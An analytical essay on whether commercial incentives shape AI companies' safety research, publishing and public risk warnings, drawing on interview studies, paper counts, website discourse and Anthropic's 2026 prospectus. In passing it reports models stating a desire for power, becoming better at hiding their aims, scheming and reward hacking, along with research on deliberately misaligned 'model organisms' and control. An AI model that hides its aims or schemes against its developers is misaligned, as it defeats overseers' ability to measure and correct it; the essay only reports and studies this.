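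### What later research adds

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds clear progress. Before about 2022, staff who tested for bias mostly improvised or reacted to a scandal. Since 2023, more companies have had regular tests, specialised jobs and binding internal policies, and for some staff the quality of their documentation counts in performance reviews. The gap between principles and daily work seems to have narrowed. In one of the studies, 26 people interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

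The complaint about priorities recurs in research from 2019 to 2025, a period in which the work became far more professional. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other AI development. This is a count of papers, many of them based on a few dozen interviews, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies behave this way. The review also includes the studies by Rakova and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check on those earlier results.

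The review also helps explain which concerns win support. In all four surveys that compared concerns, practitioners ranked privacy first, which Deng and colleagues link to existing privacy law. Rankings of fairness and transparency varied across the surveys. Two studies from 2024 and 2025 found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. In Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews, this kind of work was short of resources. The studies covered different companies, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the weak claim's prediction that companies give a risk more attention when they have more to lose by ignoring it.

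Practitioners' own values may matter as well. One survey in the review found that a representative sample of the US public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Accountability may therefore get less attention partly because the people who build AI care less about it than the public does. Such a bias in the profession could exist even in a company under no pressure to make money.

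Many practitioners in the reviewed studies also doubted the business case. They said arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance, and some feared their reviews would turn into box-ticking. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products and has a stake in its industry's reputation. The review nevertheless reports that profit-driven, fast-moving companies have often under-resourced this work.

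*Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a Swiss study by Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), found similar obstacles outside the large US technology companies. It drew on interviews with 11 people between June and September 2024 and a later workshop with 13. Money was the most frequent obstacle. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated its cost, and one participant admitted that a manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might try to get around the checks. Some interviewees worked for consultancies or compliance firms that sell this kind of help, so they had a reason to think companies spend too little on it. Participants also complained that they didn't know which laws would apply to them or what terms such as "transparency" required in daily work, though neither problem has much to do with profit.

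### Whom the interviews leave out

The four original studies rest on fewer than a hundred interviews, and the participants were not randomly selected. The researchers found them through personal contacts, social media and recommendations from earlier participants. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against taking part. The interviews could therefore overstate or understate the problems ethics staff face. People who are frustrated or have already left may be keener to talk, while those with the worst experiences may be contractually barred from doing so.

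Some of the researchers had ties to the industry too. In Wang and colleagues' study, two of the three researchers worked at Arthur, a company in the responsible AI business. One of Ali's co-authors, Andrew Smart, works at Google, according to their policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). Rakova's team included employees of the consultancy Accenture and of Spotify. These ties probably also helped the researchers gain the trust of people who were nervous about speaking.

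A more basic limit is that most of the participants were trying to persuade someone else, so they know which arguments worked but can only guess why. Many in Ahlawat and colleagues' study admitted that they had little insight into how product teams made decisions. The participants were also advocates, and the bargaining experiments suggest that advocates come to overrate their own case. A product manager might say that a proposal was vague, expensive and unlikely to help anyone, and might sometimes be right. The interviews are therefore good evidence that ethics staff find business arguments the most effective, but weaker evidence about what executives want.

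The four interview studies reveal even less about the teams that study catastrophic risks at the leading AI developers. Both Rakova and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues left out people who did only research, which probably excluded many of those who investigate whether future models could deceive their developers or escape control. All four sets of interviews ended by September 2023, before California passed its law on catastrophic risk and several safety researchers publicly quit or lost their jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics about a different subject, the obstacles to research with human participants, which included money, time and mentors who discouraged it.

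Safety teams at these companies may win support more easily than the staff in the four studies, because some of their employers consider catastrophic risk part of their mission. But they may also face the same pressure from launch dates. Interviews can't yet establish whether safety teams have an easier time, but the papers their companies publish show some of what these teams work on.

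## Which safety questions companies publish on

Published papers list their authors' employers, so anyone can count how often company and university researchers write about each safety question. These counts include the research staff whom the interview studies mostly left out. But companies decide what to release, so the counts are only an indirect measure of what they study.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. One of the study's authors, Tim O'Reilly, had argued a year earlier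 that the way to understand AI's risks is to follow the money.

### Sorting and counting the papers

The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing". About half of the papers contained at least one. An OpenAI language model then read the titles and abstracts of those papers and discarded most of them, since words like "testing" also appear in papers unrelated to safety. It put each remaining paper into one of eight categories.

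The two largest categories of company research were alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and testing and evaluation. Most of this is pre-deployment research, which is done before a model's release. Post-deployment research is the study of how a released system affects its users and society. Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for work on high-risk uses across all the generative AI papers, including those outside the safety group.

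They also split the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Without this step, a paper with thirty university authors and one Google employee would count in full for Google. The adjusted totals were 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on bias came mostly from universities. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful material in products. The companies' choice of topics also matters beyond the companies, because other researchers cite company papers 78 times on average, compared with 22 for university papers.

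High-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. They blame commercial incentives and a belief among many AI researchers that the main danger is a future catastrophe.

### The counts as rates

A gap between 4% and 6% is small for a charge of severe neglect, especially when the better-performing group sells no chatbots. The total also hides large differences between topics. Dividing each count by the 1,527 company papers or the 3,578 university papers gives these rates:

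| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company rate | University rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Behavioural effects (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
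| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The study's own figures vary a little. Its text gives 57 university papers on medicine instead of 53, and an appendix has smaller adjusted totals for both groups. None of this changes the pattern.)

Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, about twice the 12 they would have published at the university rate. They neglect false statements and coding errors less than universities do, although Strauss and colleagues list both among the business liabilities that companies neglect. This is what one would expect if profit shifts attention, because fewer mistakes make a better product. Companies published less on medicine and misinformation, with 9 and 8 papers instead of the roughly 23 on each expected at the university rate. Without accuracy, the overall gap widens to roughly 3% for companies against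 5% for universities.

Company publishing on behavioural effects is harder to explain by profit. Companies published six papers on the subject, and at the university rate they would have published seven. A profit motive would be expected to produce a larger gap, because a chatbot that flatters people may keep them coming back, which brings in revenue and gives a company a reason not to look too closely. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Lost sales can't explain why universities neglected these questions, and whatever does explain it may also have held companies back. These numbers are so small that a handful of extra papers from either group would change the comparison.

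The medical gap may also have little to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so most of the others probably applied language models to medical or financial tasks. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which would lead to more medical papers whatever companies did. The gap is weak evidence of a profit motive because profit could explain a gap in either direction. Hospitals and banks are valuable customers, so a company might publish more about them to win their trust, or less to avoid documenting its product's failures.

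Safety also makes up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%), which counts against the view that companies see safety research mainly as a threat to sales. But Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", so some of the 16% is ordinary product development.

### Predicting research from incentives

Another approach is to ask which research a company's incentives would lead it to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) asked this about Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. They deliberately left out research on systems already in use, so their count can't show whether companies neglect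 harm to users.

For each area of research, they asked whether it would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This makes a chatbot more helpful, less likely to offend users and less likely to give illegal advice, so all three incentives favour the research. Work of this kind was the largest category.

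Companies mostly have incentives not to research "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, for example by deceiving people, to test whether safety methods fix the problem. The work does little to improve a product and could produce alarming headlines. It could also create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on model organisms.

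| Research area | Papers | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Stays high |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Stays high |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Stays high |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
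| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods) | 2 | Stays low |
| Model organisms | 1 | Stays low |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays low |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims) | 0 | Some growth |

Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than incentives that apply to every company. They otherwise left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, partly because they couldn't tell which topics those values would favour.

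### What followed

Later counts use different categories and groups of authors, so they allow only a rough check. The prediction about the largest areas seems right. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, found alignment and testing growing quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index described interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning as dominant approaches. Some of the experts argued that "detection is not prevention" and doubted the value of these approaches.

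Delaney and colleagues expected companies to study power-seeking more once models became capable enough to show it. The 2026 index credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers, and notes that Google DeepMind added misalignment to its safety framework. Both fit the prediction, although a company can run tests and write policies without publishing any research.

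*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten large AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, regardless of where their authors worked. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Nineteen were about interacting AI systems, three about model organisms and two about control.

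So research on control, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up, was as rare as research on model organisms, which they expected companies to avoid. Silva's totals can't disprove the prediction, because they cover the whole field and begin well before it was made, and control was still a very new topic in 2024. But researchers across the field, many of whom have no product to protect, also published little in these areas, so the effect on a company's profits may not be the main reason such research is rare.

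Conference counts also omit research that appears only on company websites. Anthropic has published further work on model organisms on its separate alignment research blog, including an open version of a deliberately misaligned model that other researchers can practise examining. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic, which pioneered this research, might continue it against its commercial interest. Its continued work is some evidence against the strong claim, since the research brings legal and reputational risks and little direct benefit to the product, though it may help Anthropic recruit people who care about the subject.

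*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall is poor evidence that Anthropic's safety research shrank, because the count left out posts that appeared only on Anthropic's alignment blog, and the product side of the company may have started publishing more.

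### Research that companies would do anyway

A company would do safety research that pays for itself even if it didn't care about safety, so the amount of such research is little evidence of its motives. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found, 50 were on human feedback, robustness or testing, areas with fairly direct commercial or legal benefits. Those 50 papers aren't evidence that companies are indifferent to safety or that they have good intentions.

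Delaney and colleagues warn that charities and governments that fund safety research may waste money by duplicating what companies will do anyway. For example, a charity that pays for a better way to train chatbots on human feedback may mostly save companies the expense. It might achieve more by funding work that companies have little reason to do, such as safety by design.

But a company that would do some of this work anyway may not do enough of it. As with the safeguards in the worked example, it has reason to stop once further research costs more than it saves the company, even if society would gain from more. It also has reason to favour quick results. Research on human feedback includes methods that improve a chatbot now and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the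 first kind. Debate is meant for when AI systems produce work too difficult for people to judge unaided, so companies could publish many papers on human feedback and still neglect this harder problem.

Regulators increasingly require tests for dangerous abilities, so companies will develop them, but a company also benefits from a test that is easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists consider supporting independent tests as a check on the companies' own, however much companies spend on testing.

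### Other explanations for the gaps

Unpublished research is the largest source of doubt. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness research can help attackers defeat a company's defences, and that other safety research can help competitors build better models. A company may keep useful work private for either reason, or hide findings because they are embarrassing. Disputes at Google and Meta are more direct evidence of hiding embarrassing findings than any count of papers.

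Companies seem to be publishing less in general. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, but also at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. A July 2026 article in *Science*, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, reports that more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion have never led a scientific paper. Most such companies are not leading developers, so this mainly shows that an AI company can succeed without publishing.

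Technical documents about new models don't fill the gap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, and openness about models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. But Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents companies release with new models to describe their tests. Some of these cards discuss the risk of persuasion, so the count of six company papers on behavioural effects understates how much attention companies had paid to the subject.

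Access to models and data explains some of the pattern. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it usually can't see users' conversations, but the company can. This may explain why universities publish so little on persuasion, but it makes the companies' record look worse, because they should be far ahead of universities on this topic if they chose topics simply to suit their data and staff. Anthropic has shown that such research is possible with Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's app but not those who reach its models through other businesses' products.

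Convenience could influence which safety questions companies publish on as much as profit does. A researcher can run a standard test on a model and publish the score in a few days, but a study of how people's behaviour changes may take months and need volunteers. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Some of this imbalance arises because Silva defined safety narrowly and put most work on discrimination and privacy under ethics. But even among the ethics papers, only 4.8% drew on systems in use. Studies of released products are rare throughout AI research, so profit isn't needed to explain why they are rare at companies.

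The founders' beliefs could also have shaped the companies' research. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all started partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI, and someone who fears what a future model might aim to do will naturally study the model before its users. Strauss and colleagues think this outlook later spread to universities, which would help explain why universities and companies both neglect persuasion. Silva found only 28 papers, 1.3% of safety research, on control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. The founders could still have had an influence, since many people study interpretability and alignment because they fear a catastrophe.

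Researchers may also pick up their topics from the people they work with. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Hiring from the safety side could therefore shape a company's topics even if nobody considered sales, though management may have chosen to hire from that side for commercial reasons.

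Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI with Microsoft and Meta could separate the influence of founders' beliefs from that of profit, because Microsoft and Meta have similar commercial interests in AI but didn't begin with a mission to prevent catastrophe. If all four concentrate on the same topics, the founders' beliefs probably matter less. The rate calculation combines the companies' totals, so it can't be used for this comparison.

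The keyword searches also introduce errors. The behavioural category depended on words such as "persuasive", "addictive" and "sycophancy", which means flattering or agreeing with users too readily. A paper on emotional dependence on chatbots would be missed if its title and abstract used none of the listed words. The list also included "reward-hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it, so the category may include papers that have nothing to do with users. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and their data lacked an OpenAI paper, with some 13,000 citations, on training models to follow instructions. Keyword errors affect both groups, so they distort the comparison only if company and university researchers describe the same subjects in different words. Missing company papers are a bigger problem, because one or two more on persuasion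 would noticeably change a rate based on only six papers.

Recent lawsuits provide a better test of the weak claim. Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google and other companies faced a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves. Harmful effects on users' behaviour have therefore become more expensive for the companies. If profit incentives influence what companies study, their research on these effects should have grown faster than university research since then. A new count of papers might not show this growth, however, because lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep their findings private.

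## How companies describe AI risk in public, and whether the warnings serve them

Research papers mostly reach other researchers. Customers, journalists and politicians are more likely to learn how a company sees the dangers of AI from its website, interviews with its leaders and, once it sells shares to the public, the filings that securities law requires.

### Responsibility and accountability on company websites

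De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these companies because their chatbots were widely used. They searched each site for seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They then collected the top 25 results for each company, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything unrelated to safety. The collection, completed by July 2025, contains 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

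The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording gives some people authority and makes some arrangements seem natural. Two of them drew up labels such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", tested them on a few documents from each company and revised them. One researcher then labelled the whole collection, and the team looked for patterns, including what the companies left out.

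Their main finding depends on a distinction between responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, and accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote about responsibility constantly and spread it across many parties. OpenAI promised to test its models before release and pointed to its committees and expert advisers. Anthropic urged governments to act. Google called responsible AI a "collective effort" of researchers, developers, users, governments, regulators and citizens, and discussed the danger of users trusting answers too much. The companies left accountability unclear. Google, for example, promised to "help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" but didn't specify who would face consequences when something went wrong.

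In the safeguard example, the company bought protection only when its own loss from an accident was large enough. Accountability largely determines the size of that loss, so the companies were vague about a subject that directly affects their costs. Google was more specific about what it didn't want. It recommended "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability" and opposed changing general liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. It argued that the wrong rules might blame people unfairly, stifle innovation or even reduce safety. Anthropic asked for regulation to be "as surgical as possible", arguing that burdensome rules would give efforts to prevent catastrophes a bad name.

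The search terms made part of this result likely, since a search for "responsibility" will find companies talking about responsibility. But the researchers also searched for "accountability", so the vagueness about accountability is more informative. Contracts, insurance policies and courts usually settle who pays, so blog posts are an odd place to look for the answer.

A more serious limit is the lack of a comparison group without a profit motive. Hospitals, universities and government departments also publish statements that spread responsibility and avoid admitting fault, often on the advice of lawyers. Unless someone labels similar documents from a nonprofit AI developer or a public research institute, no one can tell how much of the vagueness comes from the profit motive rather than the habits of large organisations.

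De and colleagues' method also gives companies little chance of a favourable reading. When Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic", they concluded that Google was strengthening its authority over everything else by treating these uses as exceptions. They may be right, but they also treated resistance to regulation as a way of keeping control, so it is hard to think of a statement about oversight that would have counted in Google's favour. They accept that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise.

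### The same dangers in a prospectus

Before a company can sell shares on a US exchange, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission that includes a section on "risk factors", the things that could cost investors money. The law, rather than the company, decides whose losses these warnings must cover. Anthropic's prospectus, called an *S-1* after the form used to file it, became public on 26 October 2026.

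*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of its rival SpaceX. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. The length is only weak evidence of candour, because warning shareholders of a danger in the prospectus also protects the company by making it harder for them to sue over that danger if they lose money.

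Anthropic reports concerns about catastrophe, but it also presents AI's dangers as a business problem. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that people inside and outside it have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay also quotes it as warning that if its models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, the result could be safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". The company even counts a serious accident with a competitor's model as a risk, because public backlash and new rules might follow.

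In September 2026, an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) noted that estimate and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the subject. The website The State of AI predicted a "translation" of such talk into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Anthropic's S-1 mostly followed that prediction, although it kept the word "existential". Its passage about existential risk gives no probability, but Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

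Even so, some of Anthropic's admissions in the filing are plainer than the statements on its website. The website statements below come from De and colleagues' collection, and the risk factors come from the passages of the filing that ABC News, Ortutay and Nolan report.

| Danger | On Anthropic's website | In the risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Anthropic is giving priority to testing whether its models help people create chemical, biological or nuclear threats | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop such weapons, and misuse could harm the company |
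| Failing safeguards | "Constitutional Classifiers" guard against attempts to get forbidden answers | Safeguards "are incomplete", and people have already got around them |
| Progress outrunning safety | Anthropic regularly measures what its models can do and rethinks its safety measures | Safety measures may fall behind, leading to incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation |
| Models with aims of their own | Models can behave in ways their designers didn't intend, including "a stated desire for power" | Models have become better at hiding their aims, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring them |

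The threat of lawsuits from misled investors may have produced this candour. But more than a year separates the two sets of documents, and the models became far more capable in that time, so the companies also had more risks to disclose. The websites also included some warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that it couldn't predict all the ways people would abuse its technology.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", based on a register of AI harms that he created with Oxfam. Some of the harms he lists as missing, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, are unsurprising omissions because nothing links them to Anthropic's products. His better examples concern Anthropic's own customers.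 The company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

However, Chakravorti's objection fits only the risk factors, not the whole filing. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes a passage from page 186, well outside the risk factors, in which Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". The quoted passage doesn't mention Anthropic's business. Anthropic thus described harm to society in one part of the filing and harm to itself in another, though it had the same shares to sell throughout. Securities law explains that difference better than profit does, so the wording of the risk factors is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about.

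The filing is better evidence about who would bear the losses. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. The company is describing the cap on losses from the safeguard example. If the damage were large enough, most of it would fall on people who own no shares, and a list of risks to shareholders does not cover their losses.

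As a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

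### Three accusations against the warnings

Many critics think companies warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander divides their accusations into three kinds: that the warnings advertise the product, that they distract from present harms, and that they invite rules that would shut out rivals.

One argument is that warnings about AI advertise it, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers around the world agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Anthropic also courts business customers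 by emphasising how careful it is, and that reputation is worth more to customers who believe AI is dangerous. Ortutay describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways the company's main selling point.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus didn't frighten investors away. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. But nobody knows how the sale would have gone without the warnings, and fast-growing revenue gave investors a simpler reason to buy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second.

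Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also counts against the advertising argument. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal company. A company that thought talk of doom sold shares would put plenty of it in its prospectus.

The distraction argument is that every newspaper column about extinction leaves less space for plagiarism, misinformation or the water that data centres use. De and colleagues found that companies discussed bias and misinformation alongside catastrophe, which weakens the argument. The imbalance is clearer in company research, which concentrates on alignment and testing. The argument also assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, but someone frightened of AI may want stricter rules for every kind of AI harm. An experiment could test this by having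 people read a warning of extinction and then asking how much they care about bias or privacy. Even if they cared less, this would not show that companies intended that effect.

The third accusation is about regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they govern more than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's theory that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. AI seems especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few of them own most of the resources. On this view, warnings of catastrophe help large, well-connected companies because governments might respond by trusting a few of them with AI and banning everyone else.

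In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and media reports to compile 27 patterns by which companies bend public bodies to their interests. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common included attempts to control the narrative, above all with the claim that "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

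These cases can't establish what caused any particular rule. Even if an article reports that a company called a law red tape and politicians later weakened that law, they might have done so anyway. Birhane and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for deregulation in October 2025. Lobbying could explain that, but so could worries about Europe's economy. Comparing successive drafts of a law with what companies had asked for would provide stronger evidence. Companies also had strong reasons to lobby during the four events, so the count doesn't measure how they behave at other times.

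The results also fit poorly with the accusation that companies warn of catastrophe to obtain strict rules that would exclude smaller rivals. Companies with that aim would presumably ask for strict rules, but the leading narrative in the articles Birhane and colleagues analyzed was that rules are excessive or unnecessary. A company could want strict rules on one subject and few on every other, but then the critic needs to identify the rule and the rivals it would exclude. California's SB 53 is a poor candidate because its main duties apply only to large developers.

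### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Alexander's first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In the 2024 survey of conference researchers, over half saw a substantial risk of catastrophe, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Alexander also points to the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn of the danger full-time, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs an AI company, which is worth $3 billion.

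Alexander also cites people who kept warning about AI risk after leaving AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

Hundreds of academics share the fear without having a product to advertise, so companies can't simply have invented it as marketing. But Alexander reports no separate survey figure for company employees, so the survey doesn't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. Academics with no company affiliation may also still have company grants. The resignations are the best evidence of sincerity because the people who left gave up a lot to do so. Their leaving also means that some of the people most willing to make sacrifices for their beliefs no longer have a say in what the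 companies do.

Alexander's second reason is that the leaders held these views before they had companies. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk that included Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In a 2017 podcast, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

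That year Amodei also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI developers. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" Alexander uses the story to show how long Amodei has cared about safety. It equally supports Armstrong's argument that sincere leaders can't stop profit from taking priority, because Alexander adds that Brockman's pro-business side usually won these disputes.

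The third reason is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wants to impress customers can publish test scores without frightening anyone. A company that wants reporters to forget about plagiarism would be unlikely to tell them that its product might kill them. A government that believes the warnings might restrict the largest developers first, since they build the most powerful systems.

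### What the warnings have cost

Two lawsuits give this third reason some support. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids such agreements because customers benefit when rivals compete to improve their products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to hold safety talks, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

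On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The companies are also being sued for supporting a slowdown.

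Between the two suits, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. Whatever the leaders expected when they began, by October 2026 they knew the warnings could be expensive, but they kept making them. In their letter in the same prospectus, the founders describe AI as something that "can be used for ill as well as good" and say they started the company partly to avoid its dangers.

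The two suits don't settle whether the warnings serve the companies, though. Courts may dismiss both, and a warning can hurt a company in court and still benefit it overall. The State of AI says that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic", but doubts that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote the share sale. Amodei had also been giving warnings for more than a decade before the suits, so they aren't evidence of what he hoped to gain from the earlier ones.

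If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic softened its language in the prospectus, the company was most restrained in the document where frankness could affect its share price. We would expect that if the weak claim is true, but also from ordinary legal caution.

### Which remedies the companies prefer

Alexander's reasons mostly concern whether the leaders believe what they say. A sincere person can still favour the remedy that costs their employer least, much as the agents in the bargaining experiments leaned towards their clients without noticing. The choice of remedy is also part of the framing, and it can serve a company even when the danger is real.

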